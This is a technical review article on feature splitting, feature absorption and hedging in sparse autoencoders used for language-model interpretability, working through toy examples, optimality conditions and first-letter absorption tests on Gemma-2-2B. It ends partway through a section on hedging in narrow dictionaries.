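# Feature splitting and feature geometry in sparse-dictionary interpretability

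## Sparse dictionaries, features and the first reports of splitting

Sparse dictionary methods rewrite the numbers inside a neural network as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list, the dictionary, in the hope that a person can recognise what each entry stands for. The best-known method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), came into wide use on language models in 2023. Feature splitting occurs when a longer dictionary has several narrow entries in place of one broad entry. Feature geometry is the arrangement of the entries as directions in space, where they form clusters, opposite pairs, circles and curves. Both topics belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field that aims to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings as well as its outputs.

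### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called an activation. Researchers usually collect activations from either the MLP or the residual stream. The MLP is a block of neurons in each layer that applies a simple nonlinear function to each number separately. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output.

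Reading an activation one neuron at a time often fails because a single neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An alternative is to look for directions, which are fixed patterns across all the numbers in an activation. The dot product of the activation with a direction (the sum of the products of matching numbers) measures how much of that pattern the activation contains.

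The linear representation hypothesis holds that features, the properties of the input that a network represents, correspond to such directions. An activation x is then roughly a weighted sum

x ≈ a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

where each w is the direction of one feature and each a is the strength of that feature on the current input. A familiar illustration comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". The strong form of the hypothesis covers every concept in a network and the weak form only some of them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, find good support for the weak form: simple linear classifiers can read many properties from activations, and adding a direction to an activation often changes behaviour in the expected way. They also list enough counterexamples to treat the hypothesis as a useful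 approximation and not a law.

A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs far more features than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks get round the limit by using directions that overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed it happening in very small networks, and the smallest interesting case fits on a page. Take three features and two dimensions, and set the directions 120 degrees apart:

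w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two of the three directions is −½. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the activation equals w₁, and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into 1, 0 and 0, so the readout is exact. When the first two features are both present at strength 1, the readout is ½, ½ and 0, which identifies the right features but at half their strength. When all three are present at equal strength, the directions cancel and the activation is the same as when no features are present. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that no decoder can distinguish those two cases.

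Whether the arrangement works depends on how rarely the features occur. If each feature occurs independently on one input in a hundred, then about 99 in 100 of the inputs that contain any of them contain exactly one, and the readout is almost always right. Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence when they trained networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. With sparse features, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

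Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it. As Shi and colleagues observe, a network could store two features along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neurons, and every neuron would then respond to both features even though the directions do not overlap. The hypothesis nonetheless motivates most of the methods that follow. If there are more features than dimensions, a technique such as principal component analysis cannot find them all, because it returns at most one direction per dimension.

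### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that takes an activation, expresses it through a much longer list of numbers of which most are zero, and rebuilds the activation from that list. The language model itself stays frozen. Write x for the activation, with n numbers, and m for the dictionary size, with m usually much larger than n. The encoder computes

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

and the decoder computes

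x̂ = Df + c

Here E and D are learned matrices and b and c are learned offsets. Each of the m entries is a latent. Column i of D is the direction of latent i, and fᵢ is its activation strength on this input, so the decoder's output is a weighted sum of directions, exactly the form that the linear representation hypothesis supposes. Training minimises, over a large body of text,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

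The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. For a given dictionary size and training method, using fewer latents usually makes the reconstruction of the activation less accurate.

A vector of n numbers can be written as a weighted sum of more than n directions in infinitely many ways. The sparsity penalty makes the problem solvable by favoring those that use few directions at a time. Bricken and colleagues chose a one-step encoder over stronger search algorithms partly because a stronger algorithm might find features that the network itself cannot read. Their objective rewards latents only for helping to reconstruct the activation sparsely. It does not measure whether the latents are meaningful or how later parts of the network use the activation. It is therefore useful to reserve "latent" for what the SAE learns and "feature" for what the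 network represents, since only evidence can show whether the two coincide.

The main variants of the SAE differ in how they enforce sparsity. The original design penalises L1 (the sum of the activation strengths) as a proxy for L0 (the number of active latents), whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. TopK keeps the k strongest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK selects the strongest latents across a whole batch instead, so the number of active latents varies between inputs and averages k. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold below which its strength is set to zero, and penalises L0 directly using an approximate gradient.

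The later designs respond to a defect in L1 that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead*. An L1 penalty grows with the strength of active latents as well as their number, so training pushes those strengths below what accurate reconstruction needs. Halving every strength and doubling every column of D also halves the penalty without changing the output, so most L1 training fixes the columns at length one. TopK avoids both problems and lets the researcher choose L0 directly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied it to models as large as GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, where the largest dictionary had 16 million latents. But TopK gives every token the same number of latents, whether it is a full stop or a dense technical term. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) relaxed this rule in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, and their dictionary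 used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others.

An SAE describes an activation at one point in the network. It does not describe how the network computes one activation from another. A transcoder addresses this with a change of target: it reads the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so that a wide, sparse layer stands in for the original one. Dunefsky and colleagues (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, wanted statements about computation that hold across inputs. With SAEs on either side of an MLP, one can show that a latent for Polish surnames helped to activate some later latent on a particular sentence, but the MLP's nonlinearity lies between them and the connection may differ on the next sentence. With transcoders, the direct contribution of latent i to a later active latent j is

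fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the direction that latent i writes and eⱼ is the direction that latent j reads. Only the first factor depends on the input. The second comes from the weights alone. It is a fact about the transcoder, though, and carries over to the network only as far as the transcoder imitates the MLP well.

Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. A feature that persists through the network therefore does not need a new latent in every layer's dictionary. Shi and colleagues cite one case in which cross-layer latents replaced a seven-step chain. Per-layer transcoders are still used. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, uses transcoders with 163,840 latents each.

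### One base64 latent becomes three

Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave the first account of feature splitting. They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, which is about the smallest language model that has an MLP. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its MLP activations, with dictionaries ranging from 512 latents, as many as there are neurons, to 131,072.

Their best-documented example concerns base64, a way of writing binary data as text in letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary of 512 latents had one base64 latent, apparently active on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary of 4,096 had three that together covered the same tokens. One was more active on letters and another on digits. This distinction helps with prediction because the model's tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token. After a lone digit, the next token cannot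 begin with a digit, so the digit latent gave digits much less weight in predicting the next token.

The third latent had no obvious rule. The researchers noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces, and checked the other examples that activated it strongly. These contained stretches that decode to ordinary ASCII text, while the strongest examples for the other two latents did not. The researchers had not been looking for this distinction. In the dictionary with 16,384 latents, the base64 group was larger still.

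Other groups behaved similarly. A small dictionary had a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose, which promoted continuations such as "denominator" and "theorem". A larger one had a latent for "the" in machine learning text, which promoted "dataset" and "classifier", and related latents for abstract algebra ("quotient", "subgroup") and field theory ("gauge", "Lagrangian"). In one of the larger dictionaries, more than a hundred latents responded mainly to "the", each in different contexts. The finer latents therefore differed in both the inputs that activated them and their effects on the model's predictions. Because SAE training does not use those effects, this is some evidence that the distinctions are present in the network itself.

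Two controls also suggest that the latents reflect real structure in the transformer. In the first, the researchers shuffled the transformer's weights and trained a dictionary on the result. They got many latents for single tokens and others that they could not interpret. In the second, they compared dictionaries from two transformers trained from different random starts. The typical latent had a close counterpart in the other model, with a median correlation of 0.72 between their activation strengths, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Neither control tests splitting, because latents can reflect real structure in a network and still divide it up in a way that the network does not.

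To explain splitting, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return some ideal set of "true features", grouped in families with nearly parallel directions. A small dictionary would have too few latents for every member, so it would use one for the whole family. On this view, dictionary size sets the level of detail, so choosing the "correct" number of latents matters little and a small dictionary fairly summarizes a large one. However, they had already noticed that the refinement did not form a tree, since latents at one size could both split and merge to produce those at the next.

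### Changing units and unexpected structure

The microscope picture does not explain why the general base64 latent disappeared when the dictionary grew, instead of remaining alongside more specific latents. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, calls this surprising, because a hierarchy containing both "base64" and "ASCII text in base64" seems the natural result. The disappearance might mean that networks do not represent hierarchies, or that SAEs inevitably break them up. Dorrell's general question is whether odd behaviour in an SAE reflects the network or a distortion introduced by the SAE, and it applies to most of the findings in this field.

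When Bricken and colleagues plotted the latents of three dictionaries together, they found tight clusters in which latents with related meanings had small angles between them. In the simplest toy models, where features are independent and equally important, directions spread out because overlap increases the loss. One would expect much the same in a trained network if it held a plain list of unrelated features. Bricken and colleagues suggested that features with similar effects on the output need similar neuron activity, and that the theory of superposition did not account for this. Later work has found further structure, including days of the week that lie around a circle, which a list of separate directions can at best approximate piece by piece.

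The first difficulty in making an inventory of what a model represents is that the researcher chooses its length. A dictionary for the model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which about 12 million were ever active, but neither number measures how many features the model has. The publishers of Gemma Scope, a large open collection of SAEs, give the same warning about its 30 million latents. An inventory can also lose entries as it grows. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent for punctuation marks that splits into latents for full stops, commas and question marks. The model may well still use the general category, but the dictionary no longer has an entry for it. Someone who searches for "punctuation" will find nothing or, in a related failure called absorption, will find a latent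 that looks right but does not activate on some of the cases it should cover.

Splitting is just as harmful when researchers trace computation using diagrams in which latents are the nodes and the connections between them are the explanation. If a larger dictionary splits one latent into twenty, one connection becomes twenty, even though the network's weights haven't changed. The diagram then cannot show whether the network applies a single rule to a category or twenty separate rules to its members.

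## Why the sparsity objective splits general features

The training loss of an SAE is enough to produce splitting. Even if a network represents a general property along its own direction on every relevant input, the dictionary with the lowest loss may have no latent for that property. The sparsity penalty adds up latent activity on each input, so it rises when a general latent is active alongside a specific one. Moving the general direction into the specific latent lowers the penalty without reducing reconstruction accuracy.

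### Dogs and labradors

Suppose a network represents "dog" and "labrador" by perpendicular unit vectors d and l. Of the dogs mentioned in the training text, 30% are labradors. The activation is d + l when the text mentions a labrador and d when it mentions any other dog. The table compares two dictionaries on these inputs. Each dictionary has two latents with unit-length directions.

| | Separate latents | Merged latents |
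|---|---|---|
| Directions of latents 1 and 2 | d and l | d and (d + l)/√2 |
| Strengths on other dogs (70%) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Strengths on labradors (30%) | 1 and 1 | 0 and √2 |
| Mean L0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Mean L1 | 1.3 | 0.7 + 0.3√2 ≈ 1.12 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the merged one has the lower loss for every positive λ. Merging reduces L1 by about 14% and L0 by 23%, so JumpReLU's L0 penalty favours merging, if anything, more strongly than an L1 penalty does. TopK has no penalty term, but merging frees one of its k places on every labrador input, and training can use that place to represent something else.

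The one-step encoder of an SAE can compute the merged strengths exactly. Latent 1 has encoder vector d − l, so its activation is 1 on d and 0 on d + l. Latent 2 has encoder vector √2 l, so its activation is 0 on d and √2 on d + l.

The merged dictionary is a case of feature absorption. Latent 1 activates on terriers, poodles and dogs of no stated breed, and a researcher looking at examples would label it "dog". But it does not activate on labradors, where latent 2 supplies the dog direction instead.

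### The loss argument for absorption

Replacing several active latents with one aligned latent can reduce the sparsity penalty because of the triangle inequality. If every latent's direction has length one, the strengths needed to build a vector v add up to at least the length of v, and they equal it only when every active latent points along v. For example, two perpendicular latents of strength 1 build a vector of length √2 with a total strength of 2, while one latent aligned with that vector needs a strength of only √2.

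Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, apply the inequality to a general latent of strength z₁ and a specific latent of strength z₂. Moving a fraction α of the general strength into the specific latent changes their total from z₁ + z₂ to

(1 − α)z₁ + √((αz₁)² + z₂²)

which is smaller for every α above zero. Under TopK the saving appears only at α = 1, when the general latent switches off and the number of active latents falls from two to one. The formula assumes that the specific latent can point in whatever direction each input needs. A real latent has one fixed direction, so the reconstruction is exact only if the two features keep the same ratio of strengths from input to input.

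The name "absorption" comes from Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, who also gave a proof that it lowers the loss. They describe a continuous path from separate to merged latents, with a parameter δ that runs from 0 to 1. In the dog example, latent 2 has the column l + δd, and latent 1 has strength 1 − δ on labradors. The reconstruction stays perfect along the whole path, while the mean L1 falls steadily:

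mean L1 = 1.3 − 0.3δ

The end point is 1.0 and not 1.12 because the proof lets the column of latent 2 grow to length √2, which understates the latent's strength. Holding the column at length one gives 0.7 + 0.3(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)), which also falls at every step, from 1.3 to 1.12. Training by small adjustments can therefore move from separate latents to merged ones without the objective ever increasing.

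Shi and colleagues point out that the proof covers only one family of dictionaries, with perpendicular features of equal strength and no offsets, and does not establish that the best possible dictionary absorbs features. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) partly fills this gap by proving that hierarchies of concepts produce absorption patterns at partial minima, which are points where changing one set of weights while holding the rest fixed cannot lower the loss.

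Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with known features. Their basic setup had four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. One feature, the parent, occurred on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then made one of the rarer features, the child, occur only with the parent, still on 5% of inputs. The parent's latent stopped activating whenever the child was present, and the child's latent came to include both features' directions. The two unrelated features were unaffected.

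In a second experiment, the strength of the parent feature varied from input to input, and absorption was not always complete. With parent and child both at 1.00, the child's latent had strength 1.27 and the parent's had 0.22. These total 1.49, whereas separate latents would total 2. When the parent feature fell to 0.75, its latent switched off. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. The child's latent contains the two directions in a fixed proportion, and weak activity in the parent's latent corrects that proportion when it doesn't match the input. Absorption also occurred in a BatchTopK dictionary trained on 12 features with no L1 penalty. The same group then looked for absorption in language models, using latents for the first letter of a word.

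### From absorption to full splitting

With more latents, the general one can disappear altogether. Suppose now that every dog is a labrador, a poodle or a terrier, all equally common, and that each breed has its own direction, perpendicular to d and to the other breeds' directions. Every activation is then the sum of d and one breed direction, with a squared length of 2.

If the dictionary has only one latent for dogs, a general dog latent gives the lowest reconstruction error. Its direction is d plus a third of each breed direction, and it leaves a mean squared error of 2/3. With two latents, the error can fall to 1/3 if one represents labradors and the other represents the remaining dogs. This is another example of absorption, because the second latent responds to dogs in general but not to labradors. With three latents, one for each breed, the error is zero, and exactly one latent is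 active on each dog, at strength √2.

Allowing a fourth latent does not bring back the general dog latent. A dictionary with one dog latent and three breed latents would also reconstruct perfectly, but every dog would activate two latents with a total strength of 2. With only the three breed latents, each dog activates one latent at a strength of 1.41, so the split dictionary is both sparser and smaller. This explains why the general base64 latent disappeared from the larger dictionaries. If the narrower latents cover every case, a general latent increases the sparsity penalty without improving reconstruction.

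The breed latents are also more similar to each other than the underlying breed directions are. The network's directions for "labrador" and "poodle" are perpendicular, but the latents (d + l)/√2 and (d + p)/√2, where p is the poodle direction, have a cosine similarity of ½ because both contain d. Related latents can thus form a cluster even when the network has only a shared general direction and a set of unrelated specific ones.

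### Common combinations of features

Dorrell credits Till (2024) with the more general argument that an SAE with enough latents should encode combinations of features rather than the features themselves. The argument applies to any features that often occur together, whether or not they form a hierarchy.

Suppose three perpendicular features always have strength 1, the first two are common and often occur together, and the third is rare. A dictionary with three latents could give each feature its own latent, or it could use the third latent for the combination of the first two and leave out the rare feature. With λ = 0.1, each joint occurrence of the first two features adds 0.195 to the loss if they have separate latents and 0.139 if they share one. Each occurrence of the rare feature adds about 0.90 more to the loss if it has no latent. Using the third latent for the combination therefore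 gives a lower total loss whenever the pair occurs more than about 16 times as often as the rare feature, and frequencies in language differ by much larger factors.

Lowering λ raises the threshold, which helps the rare feature, but it also weakens the sparsity pressure that the method depends on. Adding a fourth latent makes room for the rare feature only if that latent wouldn't improve the representation of the common pair. When the two common features occur together in varying proportions, the new latent may represent a second mixture of them instead.

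Till's argument reverses the interpretation of the many latents for "the" given by Bricken and colleagues, who take finer latents to be closer to the network's true features. If Till is right, the network could have one direction for "the" and one for each subject, and the larger dictionary would contain latents for their combinations. Both accounts predict finer latents in larger dictionaries, so finding them doesn't show which account is right.

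The argument proved hard to test on artificial data. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used toy data made of features that occur in sets. A commenter objected that the first dataset's natural directions were the combinations, not the features the author had intended, so an SAE that found the combinations was right. The author agreed. If two properties always appear together in the same proportion, nothing in the activations marks them as two features, so claiming that an SAE has learned a "combination" requires other evidence about what the parts are.

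### Which latents can coexist

Dorrell replaces these separate examples with a condition that any optimal dictionary must satisfy. The analysis has no encoder, so the strengths on each input take whatever non-negative values minimise the loss. The penalty is L1, and every direction has length one. Dorrell then asks which dictionaries are local optima, meaning that no small change to the strengths or directions lowers the loss.

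Write fⱼ for the strength of latent j, and uⱼ for that strength divided by its mean over all inputs. Let θₖⱼ be the angle between the directions of latents k and j. For every latent k, a local optimum must satisfy

(1 − cos θₖ₁, 1 − cos θₖ₂, …) ∈ convex hull of {(u₁, u₂, …) on inputs where fₖ = 0}

The convex hull of a set of points contains the points and all their weighted averages. The left side depends only on the directions of the latents, and the right side depends on what the other latents do while latent k is off. For a single pair, provided that both latents are off on at least one input, the condition reduces to

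1 − cos θₖⱼ ≤ the largest value of uⱼ on inputs where fₖ = 0

In words, latent j must sometimes be strong while latent k is off, and the more their directions differ, the stronger it must be.

Unrelated features easily satisfy the inequality. If latent j is active on 1% of inputs, always at the same strength, then uⱼ is 100 whenever it is active, and the left side is at most 2. One input where j is active and k is not is enough to satisfy the inequality.

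The pair "dog" and "labrador" fails the condition. If latent k is the dog latent, the right side is zero, because the labrador latent is off on every input where the dog latent is off. The left side is 1 when the two directions are perpendicular and zero only when they are identical. A latent that is active only when another one is active therefore cannot be part of an optimal dictionary, whatever the angle between their directions.

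Reducing the dog latent by a small amount ε on labradors and adding ε times d to the labrador latent's column leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The L1 penalty falls in proportion to ε, while the increase in loss from the slightly longer column grows only with ε². The change therefore always lowers the loss for small enough ε, which is the source of the instability. If some labradors appeared without the dog feature, the same change would require a negative strength on those inputs, which the method does not allow.

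Mutually exclusive categories are stable for the same reason. While "labrador" is off, "poodle" is free to be fully on. For categories with frequencies qⱼ, at most one of which is present at a time, Dorrell shows that one latent per category satisfies the condition exactly when, for every k,

Σ qⱼ(1 − cos θₖⱼ) ≤ 1

where the sum covers all the other categories and some inputs contain none of them. With perpendicular directions, the left side is just the total frequency of the other categories, which is always below 1. For the breed latents, with their cosines of ½, it is half that frequency.

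Splitting and absorption both turn a hierarchy into exclusive categories. Splitting divides "dog" into "labrador", "poodle" and "terrier", while absorption divides it into "labrador" and "any other dog". Dorrell therefore treats absorption as splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the above". *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) also defines splitting in terms of exclusive categories, as replacing a broad latent with narrower ones that together cover the same inputs with almost no overlap. Heavy overlap would activate many latents at once and defeat the sparsity constraint.

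The general feature is still distorted when the dictionary leaves out the specific one. A second condition from Dorrell, on the reconstruction error, implies that if an optimal dictionary has a dog latent but no labrador latent, the dog latent must tilt towards l, however different the two directions are. The one-latent dictionary for three breeds has a similar tilt, since its "dog" direction includes a third of every breed.

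### Very wide dictionaries

Independent features satisfy Dorrell's condition, but that condition concerns only changes to latents already in use. It is therefore compatible with Till's claim that an SAE will learn combinations of independent features when the dictionary has spare latents. In the notation used here, Dorrell shows that an unused latent can lower the loss whenever some input has a reconstruction error longer than λ/2. At an optimum, the L1 penalty reduces each active latent's strength enough to leave an error of exactly λ/2 along that latent's direction. If two latents with different directions are active on the same input, the total error must be longer than λ/2. For perpendicular latents, it is about 0.71λ. A spare latent aligned with that input will then reduce the loss.

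The process stops only when no input activates two latents with different directions. Each activation is then represented by at most one latent, which points toward it from the decoder's offset c. Activations on the same ray from c can share a latent because they differ only in their distance from c, and activations within λ/2 of c need no latent. The smallest dictionary that reaches the lowest possible loss therefore has one latent for each ray of data. Dorrell confirmed this for points on a two-dimensional cross, where a dictionary with 30 latents used only four, one for each arm. Data along a single line needs at most two latents, which explains the pairs of latents with opposite directions in some SAEs.

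Language model activations lie in a space of hundreds of dimensions, where nearly every activation has its own ray, so the limit of splitting is a dictionary that memorises its training data. No practical dictionary comes close to this limit. For the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used, Dorrell's guarantee that every local optimum is a global one would require more than 10¹⁹ latents. The result still indicates that the loss favours more splitting, and nothing in the loss marks a width at which splitting should stop because the dictionary has found the right features.

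Two other results support this conclusion without assuming any hierarchy. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) considers data in two clouds, centred on opposite points and spread equally in every direction. The natural dictionary has two latents, one for each centre. Shi and colleagues report that, in 100 dimensions, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best two-latent dictionary at every penalty weight up to about 7. The spread within each cloud has no preferred directions, so even if the extra latents describe it, none of them corresponds to anything in particular.

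*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows the same tendency for features that occupy several dimensions. Even when the dictionary contains a complete set of perpendicular directions for such a feature, adding more directions between them lowers the L1 loss. A unit vector midway between two perpendicular directions has an L1 loss of 1.41 when built from both and 1 when built from a latent of its own.

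### A test on GPT-2 small

Dorrell checked the condition on an existing SAE with 24,576 latents, trained with an L1 penalty on layer 8 of GPT-2 small using OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. In a sample of about 65,000 tokens from OpenWebText, about 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of tokens, and none of their 14 million ordered pairs violated the pairwise condition. Including rarer latents raised the number of pairs to 77 million, again without a violation. Dorrell also tested the 25 latents that came closest to failing against sets of up to 100 others, and none failed.

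Violations appeared when Dorrell applied the same SAE to activations it had not been trained on. Layer 4 produced 146 violating pairs, layer 6 produced 22, and layer 10 produced three. Layers 7 and 9, which are next to layer 8, produced none. English Wikipedia produced no violating pairs either, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did.

Whether two latents form a hierarchy can depend on the data. One latent responds to foreign words in English text, and another responds to words such as "as" and "like". On OpenWebText the two are almost never active together. On French Wikipedia the foreign-word latent is active so widely that the other is never active without it, so the two form a strict hierarchy. If the training data had included French text, the sparsity objective would have pushed the two latents into a different arrangement.

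The absence of violations on the training text is consistent with the theory, but it is weaker evidence than 77 million pairs might suggest. A single token on which the specific latent is active without the general one can be enough for a pair to pass, so the test detects little except perfect hierarchies. Violations were also very rare on unfamiliar data, with only 146 even in layer 4. The comparison across layers and datasets is more persuasive because it shows that pairs can fail the test, and that failures become more common as the data becomes less like the SAE's training data.

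The condition is necessary for a dictionary to be optimal, but not sufficient. It also describes ideal dictionary learning under an L1 penalty, which does not use an SAE's encoder. In a real SAE, the encoder makes each latent active on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so the SAE cannot produce many of the activity patterns available to an ideal dictionary. The two methods agree when all the latents have perpendicular directions, which is impossible in a dictionary with more latents than dimensions.

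In a toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues let the child feature occur without its parent 5% of the time, which is more than enough for perpendicular latents to pass Dorrell's pairwise test. The trained SAE still partly absorbed the parent. The parent's latent had strength 1.00 when the parent occurred alone and 0.67 when the child was also present. So absorption in trained SAEs can extend beyond the strict hierarchies that the test rules out, to features that usually occur together.

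### What splitting implies about the network

Splitting alone is not evidence that a network lacks the general feature. In the example with three breeds, the network has a dog direction and uses it for every dog, but the best dictionary has no dog latent.

No penalty on the activations can reveal whether a network uses a general dog feature or a separate feature for each breed. Suppose that one network has a dog direction d, and a second has only three breed directions that happen to have cosines of ½ with one another. The two networks' activations could be identical, in which case any dictionary trained on them would be too, and a linear classifier for "dog" would succeed equally well on both. The networks would differ in how their later layers use the activations. If those layers use d, removing it should disrupt everything the network does with dogs of any breed, including breeds that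 the researcher did not use to find d. If they use each breed direction separately, the network has three rules that happen to agree.

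## Absorption and hedging in trained dictionaries

To find absorption in a language model, researchers need a property they can identify on each token without the SAE. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. The spelling determines the correct label, and "starts with S" forms a hierarchy with each word that starts with S. The model can also name the letter when prompted, so researchers can check which latents affect its answer.

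### The first-letter test

The main experiments used Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google, and the Gemma Scope SAEs for its residual stream, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. Every test word was a single token made of English letters. The prompt gave solved examples, such as T for "tartan" and M for "mirth", and then asked for the first letter of a test word such as "dog". The researchers recorded the activation at the token "dog".

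The researchers used linear probes as the reference. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and outputs yes if the sum is high enough, so its weights define a direction. The researchers trained one probe per letter on 80% of the words and tested the probes and latents on the other 20%. They then matched each letter to the latent whose encoder vector had the highest cosine similarity with the probe. Usually one or two latents had much higher similarity than the rest, and a second selection method gave nearly identical results.

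The matched latents performed worse than the probes in every SAE. At low L0, they rarely activated on words with a different first letter (high precision) but missed many words with the right one (low recall). At high L0, they had low precision and high recall. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also varied by letter, and for rare letters such as "z" it was the lowest available.

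### The latent that misses "short"

Latent 6510 in one layer-3 SAE (16,000 latents, L0 of 59) seems to represent "starts with S". It activates on most words that begin with S and has an F1 score of 0.81. It does not activate on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word such as "SHORT", activates instead.

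Latent 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But latent 1085 activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the probe direction.

To test whether the model uses that contribution, the researchers ablated each latent in turn by setting its strength to zero. They measured the change in the margin between the correct letter's logit (the model's score for a possible next token) and the average logit of the other 25 letters. Ablating latent 1085 on "short" reduced this margin by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect close to 0.5. When they removed only the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared, so it had come from the latent's letter information and not from anything else about the word "short".

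To count such cases across a whole SAE, the researchers first had to separate absorption from ordinary splitting. In one layer-0 SAE, the letter L has one latent for lowercase and another for uppercase. A user who finds both has lost nothing. The researchers therefore trained classifiers on growing sets of latents and treated an extra latent as part of the split if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. They then collected the words that the probe classified correctly but on which all of these main latents were silent. A miss counted as absorption if the latent with the largest ablation effect met two conditions: a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025, and an effect at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent. The absorption rate is

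number of absorbed words / number of words with that letter that the probe classifies correctly

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and at lower L0, with no clear pattern by layer. Absorption also occurred in SAEs with an L1 penalty on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and in TopK SAEs on the Llama model.

These rates are probably underestimates. The test doesn't count cases where the main latent still activates weakly or where several latents share the missing direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it gives its answer, so ablating anything at the original word has little effect.

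### The absorption score in SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for SAEs, replaced the ablation step with a calculation that works at every layer. Let p be the probe's direction at length one. An active latent with strength fᵢ and direction dᵢ contributes fᵢ(dᵢ · p) to the reconstruction along p. Let M be the total contribution of the main latents, and A the total from other latents with positive contributions. If M is less than the activation's own component along p, the absorption score for that word is

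A / (A + M)

and otherwise it is zero. The score for the SAE is the average over all test words that the probe classifies correctly. A word like "short", on which the main latent is silent, scores 1. If the main latent supplies three quarters of the direction and other latents supply the rest, the word scores 0.25, so partial absorption now counts. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives a simple example for a whole letter: if the main latent misses three words in ten and other latents fully cover them, the score is 30%. For a trained SAE, *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a score of about 0.21.

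Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of seven designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Absorption worsened with width in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, which also train smaller dictionaries nested inside the large one. Absorption lessened as L0 rose.

The score is less selective than the original test. With the default settings, any active latent with a positive contribution along p counts towards A, however small the contribution and whatever the latent responds to. Some of the score may therefore reflect accidental overlap between directions. Such overlap is unlikely to explain the trend with L0, because it should increase with the number of active latents, but the score falls as L0 rises.

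A low score does not guarantee a reliable latent, either. If the main latent misses a word and no other latent supplies the direction, the miss adds nothing to the score, even though a user relying on that latent would overlook the word.

The test's most serious limit is that it needs correct labels and a probe that can find the property. It therefore measures absorption of first letters, but not how much an SAE absorbs "deception" or "legal language". Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their supervised tests examine only a small fraction of each dictionary. Absorption results also vary with the model, and followed a substantially different pattern on the much smaller Pythia-160M. They attribute this difference to that model's weaker grasp of concepts such as spelling.

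### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Absorption grows with dictionary width, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a smaller dictionary produces a different error. When a dictionary has too few latents for two correlated features, one latent tends to represent a mixture of them.

Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, not from the sparsity penalty. The earlier example, in which 30% of dogs are labradors, shows this with a single latent that uses the same vector to read and write, without offsets or a penalty. A latent that points exactly along the dog direction has a mean squared error of 0.30, because it misses the labrador direction in every labrador. Tilting the latent about 20 degrees towards that direction reduces the error to 0.19. The tilted latent adds a little "labrador" to every terrier, but the improvement on labradors outweighs this added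 error.

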